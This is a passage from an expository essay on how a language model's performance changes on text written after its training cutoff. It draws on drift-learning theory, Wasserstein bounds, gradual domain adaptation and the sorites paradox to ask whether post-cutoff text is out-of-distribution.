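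$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le K \cdot d(x, y)$$

for every pair of items, where *d* is some measure of the distance between them. If *K* is 2, two items that are 0.1 apart can differ in loss by at most 0.2.

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that items in *P* would have to move to turn *P* into *Q*. In the newspaper example, 5 percent of the articles moved from topic 1 to a new topic. If those topics are 1 unit apart, *W* is 0.05, and if they are 10 units apart, *W* is 0.5. The total variation distance is 0.05 in both cases because it ignores how far apart the topics are.

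To prove this, we match the items in *P* with the items in *Q* so that the average distance between matched items is as small as possible. The losses of two matched items differ by at most *K* times the distance between them, so the average losses differ by at most *K* times the average distance.

Suppose *K* is 2 and text drifts by 0.01 a month. The average loss can change by at most 0.02 in one month. Over a year, the distance is at most 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, so the loss can change by at most 2 × 0.12 = 0.24. A model with a loss of 3.0 nats this December would have a loss between 2.76 and 3.24 next December. The real change may be much smaller, partly because text doesn't always drift in one direction. For example, football reports come back every August, so text from one August may be closer to text from the next than the sum of the monthly steps between them.

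Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a version of this bound for classifiers with two classes. Their constant is

$$K = \rho\sqrt{R^2 + 1},$$

where *R* limits how fast the classifier's output changes with the input, and *ρ* limits how fast the loss changes with the output or with the right answer. The 1 under the square root allows for changes in the right answer.

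That allowance matters for the mayor question. If *P* and *Q* described only the wording of questions, the bound wouldn't apply after the election, because the loss would compare the model's answer with a different name and *f* would no longer be the same function. It could look as if the loss must stay the same, since the wording would be. Including the right answer in each item fixes this, because the election then creates a difference between *P* and *Q*. But estimating *W* then requires the new answers as well as the new text.

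### How much the bound tells us about a language model

The bound is only informative if *K* is fairly small, and nobody can guarantee that for language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues note that the exact constant of a neural network is very hard to compute, so researchers use upper limits instead. Self-attention, which lets a transformer relate tokens to one another, has no finite constant over all possible inputs. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues therefore changed the design and constrained the network's weights throughout training.

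A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 predicted 21 percent of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. The limit had to rise to $10^{264}$ to match the ordinary model. That limit applies to the network's output rather than its loss, but if *K* were anywhere near that large, the bound would allow any change in performance.

A model with a huge upper limit isn't necessarily erratic. Newhouse and colleagues measured the largest internal value each model produced on a batch of 393,000 tokens. It was 160 for the model with the limit of $10^{264}$ and 148,480 for the ordinary one, so they conclude that the first model operates far from the worst case. Real models may well respond smoothly to most real text, but this would have to be measured, because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

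Text also changes in discrete steps. A photograph can get 1 percent darker, but the smallest possible change to a sentence is one token, and inserting "not" can reverse the right answer. Measuring distance between embeddings doesn't solve this. If two sentences have embeddings 0.01 apart and the model is right on one and wrong on the other, *K* is at least 100.

For scores that stay between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, one can avoid the problem by giving up on similarity altogether. Set the distance between any two different items to 1. The Wasserstein distance then equals the total variation distance, *K* is at most 1, and the bound becomes

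$$|E_P f - E_Q f| \le TV(P, Q).$$

If 5 percent of a newspaper's articles move to a new topic, a model's accuracy on the newspaper can't change by more than 5 percentage points, however erratically it responds to individual articles. So the argument doesn't need to assume anything about the model, including that it treats similar inputs similarly.

The argument then depends entirely on the premise that drift is gradual, in a sense that is difficult to check. The bound needs an upper limit on the total variation distance between two months, but a classifier can only set a lower limit. Word counts barely separated research papers from February and March 2023, which supports the premise but doesn't supply the upper limit.

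### What the theory of drift proves

*Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) considers a learner that receives random examples one at a time while the distribution shifts slightly throughout. The paper's upper limit on the learner's error first falls in proportion to *d*/*t*, where *t* is the number of examples so far and *d* is the VC-dimension, a measure of how rich a set of rules the learner chooses from. The limit then settles at a level that depends on *d* and grows with the square root of the largest change that the shift can make to the probability of any set of inputs. After that point, more examples don't lower the limit, because the older ones come from a distribution that has since changed.

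Learning is harder when the right answers can drift along with the inputs. For that case, *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* shows that a learner can get within *ε* of the best available rule if the distribution changes by no more than about $\varepsilon^3/d$ per example, ignoring a logarithmic factor. It also proves that a limit of about this size is necessary, so even gradual change can be too fast to learn from. Halving the permitted error requires drift about eight times slower.

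Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, object to measuring drift by the total difference in probability, as earlier theorists had done. That difference can be large even when learning is easy, and it ignores what the learner is trying to do. They use the discrepancy instead:

$$\text{disc}(D, D') = \max_{h \in H} |L_{D'}(h) - L_D(h)|$$

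Here *H* is the set of rules that the learner might choose, and $L_D(h)$ is the average loss of rule *h* on distribution *D*. Two distributions are close in this sense if every rule in *H* has about the same average loss on both. If the rules in *H* depend only on the words, a change of fonts on news sites produces a discrepancy of zero.

They prove that a rule's loss on the next distribution is, with high probability, at most the sum of its average loss on the training examples, the average discrepancy between the training distributions and the next one, and some terms that depend on sample size and shrink as it grows. This creates a trade-off. Using more old examples reduces random error but brings in data from further away. With the constants left out, the extra error from training on only the last *m* examples is roughly

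$$\sqrt{d/m} + m\Delta,$$

where Δ is the discrepancy between one example's distribution and the next. Take *d* = 4 and Δ = 0.001:

| Examples used | Random error | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |

The best choice is 100 examples. If drift were eight times slower, the best choice would be 400 and the total error would be 0.15. In this theory, the age at which a training example becomes too old depends on the speed of drift and the richness of the rules. That age is a compromise between two errors and doesn't correspond to a break in the data.

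Some experiments by Thomas and colleagues suggest that training on old text can also make language models worse at handling newer text. They trained models on either all the web text available up to a given date or only the last five years of it. The models trained on recent text usually predicted the next year's web pages and biomedical abstracts better, but they had no clear advantage on arXiv papers. The researchers also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using a fixed number of labelled examples. Taking the examples from the latest year instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the following year by 2.63 points on average. The effect of old data therefore differs by subject, which is evidence against a single cutoff for all text.

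The average discrepancy also shows that the cutoff date itself may matter little. Suppose a model trains on equal amounts of text from each of 120 months, and text drifts by at most Δ per month. The last training month is then up to 59.5Δ away from the training data on average, since most of those data are years old. This bound rises by only Δ, to 60.5Δ, for the first month after the cutoff, and reaches 71.5Δ a year after the cutoff. However, a large language model can pick up clues to a text's date and rely more on what it learned from recent text, so distance from the newest training text may matter more than these figures suggest.

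The theory is also hard to apply to real models because the best number of examples depends on Δ, which nobody knows beforehand. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) points out that much of the earlier work requires either knowing the drift error in advance or having several samples from each distribution, although some newer algorithms adapt to the drift. The classical results also assume independent examples, but web documents often contain text copied from one another.

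#### A classifier that stands still

In most of this theory, the learner keeps receiving examples, whereas a language model stops receiving them at its training cutoff. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) also consider a classifier that is not updated, and prove that two small shifts can raise its loss from zero to the maximum.

Suppose one class is at the point (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and a classifier outputs the first coordinate and uses its sign to decide the class. Its outputs are 1 and −1, both correct and confident, so its loss is 0. If both classes rotate 45 degrees around the origin, the outputs shrink to about 0.71 and −0.71. These are still correct, but the loss rises to 0.29 because it also penalizes low confidence. After another 45 degrees, both outputs are 0, so the classifier can no longer tell the classes apart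 and its loss is 1, even though a new straight line would separate them perfectly.

Kumar and colleagues also give a real example, using American high-school yearbook portraits labelled by gender. A classifier trained on portraits from 1905 to 1935 correctly labelled 98 percent of other portraits from those years but only 75 percent of those from 1969 to 1973.

Their main result concerns a method that uses the unlabeled photographs in between. The classifier labels slightly newer photographs itself, trains on those labels, and moves on to the next period. This gradual self-training reached 84 percent accuracy, while going straight to the newest photographs reached 77 percent. They prove an upper bound on the error that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues later proved, under different assumptions, a bound that grows only in proportion to the number of steps. So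 gradual change helps people who keep updating a model, since each small step can prepare it for the next. It doesn't help a model that stays fixed, whose errors can add up until it is useless.

### Smooth averages and sudden failures

A smooth average can also hide abrupt failures. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test correctly at its cutoff, and each month the answer to another question changes, so the model gets it wrong. Its score falls steadily to 88 percent after a year, even though each of the twelve failures happened on a particular day. The decline is smooth only because those days are spread out. If all 100 questions were about members of one government, a single election could take the score from 100 percent to 0.

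The same curve could come from a test on which every answer gets slightly worse. After a year, each of 100 summaries might earn 88 percent of its original marks. The two cases have the same average but call for different responses. If twelve answers are wrong, looking up those twelve facts would restore the full score. When every summary is slightly worse, there is no particular item to fix, and the developer may have to retrain the model.

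The ordinary Wasserstein distance averages over items, so it is small if every item moves slightly or if a few items move a long way. Kumar and colleagues use a stricter version, the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which is the furthest that any item has to move under the best matching. If the topics in the newspaper example are a distance of 1 apart, the ordinary distance is 0.05 and the stricter one is 1. If the stricter distance is small and *K* is moderate, each new item has an old counterpart with nearly the same loss, whereas a small ordinary distance guarantees only that the losses are close on average.

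The stricter distance is usually large when a new topic enters the news, because there is nothing about an event on Monday and a lot about it on Tuesday, while the rest of the news stays the same. Kumar and colleagues tested this type of shift by mixing in more and more images from the target period, instead of letting the images themselves change gradually, and found that gradual self-training did not help. Results about small changes in every item therefore don't automatically apply to small changes in the mix, which are gradual in a weaker sense.

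#### Events that arrive all at once

Some events can also abruptly change the text that a particular user cares about, even while the web as a whole drifts gradually. Suppose a flood in Eastmere takes up 40 percent of the local newspaper the next morning and one part in 100,000 of everything published on the web. The total variation distance from the day before is about 0.4 for the newspaper and about 0.00001 for the web.

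This is a good objection to the smoothness argument, but it doesn't support the date rule. A sudden event such as the flood can create a sharp boundary on the day it happens, and that day would match the model's cutoff only by chance. If the cutoff was five months before the flood, five months of ordinary local news come after the cutoff and before the jump. If the cutoff came after the flood, the training data covers both sides of the jump.

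#### Exposure

Exposure is naturally connected to the cutoff. A text is either in the training data or not, and one written after data collection ended can't be. A model that has memorized an exam question may answer it correctly yet fail when one number is changed. The two versions are almost the same input, so memorization contradicts the premise that a model responds similarly to similar inputs.

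The size of the resulting step depends on how many items from just before the cutoff the model has seen. Suppose seeing a question in training raises a model's accuracy on it by 10 points. The training data contain 40 percent of the questions from a year before the cutoff, 5 percent of those from the last month, and none from later. The decline in exposure then lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points during the year before the cutoff and by only 0.5 points at the cutoff. If the training data also contained 40 percent of the last month's questions, the drop at the cutoff would be 4 points.

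Because training data can contain near copies of a text, a model's exposure to even a single text is a matter of degree. How close a copy must be to count also has no sharp answer.

### Borderline cases and clear ones

Even if performance changes gradually, it doesn't follow that the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text is empty. A standard philosophical example of this mistake is the heap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain to a collection that isn't a heap won't make it one. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap.

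The equivalent argument about text starts with text from the day of the cutoff, which is in-distribution. One more day can't make the difference, so text from any later date is in-distribution too. The argument also works in reverse. Text from a thousand years in the future is surely out-of-distribution for today's models, and one day less can't make the difference, so text from tomorrow is out-of-distribution. These conclusions contradict each other, so something must be wrong with repeatedly applying the assumption that one day can't make the difference, even though it seems harmless each time.

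Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, describes a vague word as one with borderline cases, and his examples show that it can also have clear ones. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, although no exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest. Similarly, a football report from the day after the cutoff is clearly in-distribution for a current language model, and Python code is clearly out-of-distribution for talkie, which was trained on pre-1931 text. The method paper is a borderline case whichever side of the cutoff it falls on.

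Some series have no boundary to look for. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sorites paradox needs a word that is true of the first case and false of the last. If a model shortens football reports from twenty years after its cutoff as well as it shortens old ones, then no report in that period is out-of-distribution for this task in any sense that matters to the user.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the heap argument. Some think "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. This is hard to believe of "out-of-distribution", which researchers use in several incompatible ways. Supervaluationists hold that there is a last number of grains that isn't a heap, because every acceptable way of making the word precise produces one. They also hold that no particular number is the last. Others think "this is a heap" can be true to a degree. Delia Graff Fara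 defended the view that the boundary is sharp but moves with the speaker's interests.

Machine-learning researchers don't have to wait for this debate to end. They can define "out-of-distribution" as a technical term if the definition serves some purpose, even though nobody can decree what "heap" means in English. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the mathematician Émile Borel thought in 1907 that questions about whether a word like "heap" applies are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". Whether post-cutoff text is out-of-distribution may be the same kind of question until someone says what the answer will be used for.

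### Distance, date or threshold

One response is to drop the boundary and report a distance. A researcher would state that a model's excess loss on a collection is 0.07 nats, or that the model's accuracy is 3 points lower than on older text, instead of calling the collection out-of-distribution. Readers can then see how large the difference is and draw their own conclusions. Reporting a distance also suits research on drift, where the main result is the shape of the curve over time, which a label would hide.

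Choosing the distance is difficult because text can change in vocabulary, in subject and in which answers are right, and there is no obvious way to combine these into one number. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar problem with words like "good", which don't specify which qualities count or how much weight each has. Discrepancy is a sensible choice because it takes the task into account. For a single model already in use, *H* contains only one rule, and the discrepancy is the change in that model's average loss. Measuring it requires test items from the new period, with answers if the task has them. The discrepancy alone doesn't settle yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a program should search the web or a developer should retrain the model.

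A second option is to keep the date but treat it as a convention, like a voting age. People mature gradually, but a fixed age is easy to check and treats everyone alike. A supervaluationist could accept this as picking one of many acceptable boundaries. The chosen date doesn't have to be the stated cutoff, and a careful user might set it six months earlier.

The cutoff date works best as a convention for separating text that could have been in the training data from text that could not. It would be an acceptable convention for where performance declines only if most failures began near the cutoff, and the smooth performance curves give little reason to expect that.

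The remaining option is to set a threshold for each task. Let *τ* be the largest excess loss that a user will tolerate, and suppose excess loss starts at zero at the cutoff and rises by 0.01 a month. Text reaches the limit *τ*/0.01 months after the cutoff.

| Months after the cutoff | Excess loss | With a tolerance of 0.06 | With a tolerance of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | Within | Within |
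| 6 | 0.06 | Limit reached | Within |
| 9 | 0.09 | Beyond | Within |
| 12 | 0.12 | Beyond | Limit reached |

Text from month 9 is out-of-distribution for one user and in-distribution for the other, even though they use the same model and the same loss curve and don't disagree about any fact. Each boundary is sharp because the user chose a numerical threshold, which is possible even when loss rises gradually.

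Costs can determine where to set the threshold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes this point about classifiers, whose probability thresholds depend partly on how much the possible outcomes matter. Suppose a web search costs 1 cent and a wrong answer costs the user 20 cents. Searching is worthwhile once more than 5 percent of answers are out of date. If another 1 percent go out of date each month, searching becomes worthwhile after month 5. If a wrong answer costs 10 dollars, the break-even point is 0.1 percent, and searching is worthwhile from the first month.

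A boundary set by a tolerance for excess loss is only as exact as the measurements behind it. If the true rise in excess loss could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.012 a month, excess loss reaches a tolerance of 0.12 between month 10 and month 15. On the day a model comes out, there may also be no newer model to measure excess loss against, so the user would have to estimate the monthly rise from older models and hope it still applies.

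Different users' thresholds can also combine into a smooth curve. Suppose users' tolerances follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Text from month 6 exceeds the limit for 16 percent of users, text from month 9 for 50 percent, and text from month 12 for 84 percent. Borel proposed a similar model of vague words, in which each speaker may draw the line in a different place and the share who apply the word rises gradually. This would explain why people can argue about whether last year's papers are out-of-distribution even though each has a usable rule.

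A threshold on average loss would still miss a change of mayor, because one changed name hardly moves an average over thousands of questions. The town's information desk would do better with separate rules for different kinds of request. It could look up the holder of a public office every time, even if the model's training ended last week, and let the model summarize match reports for as long as the summaries stay good.
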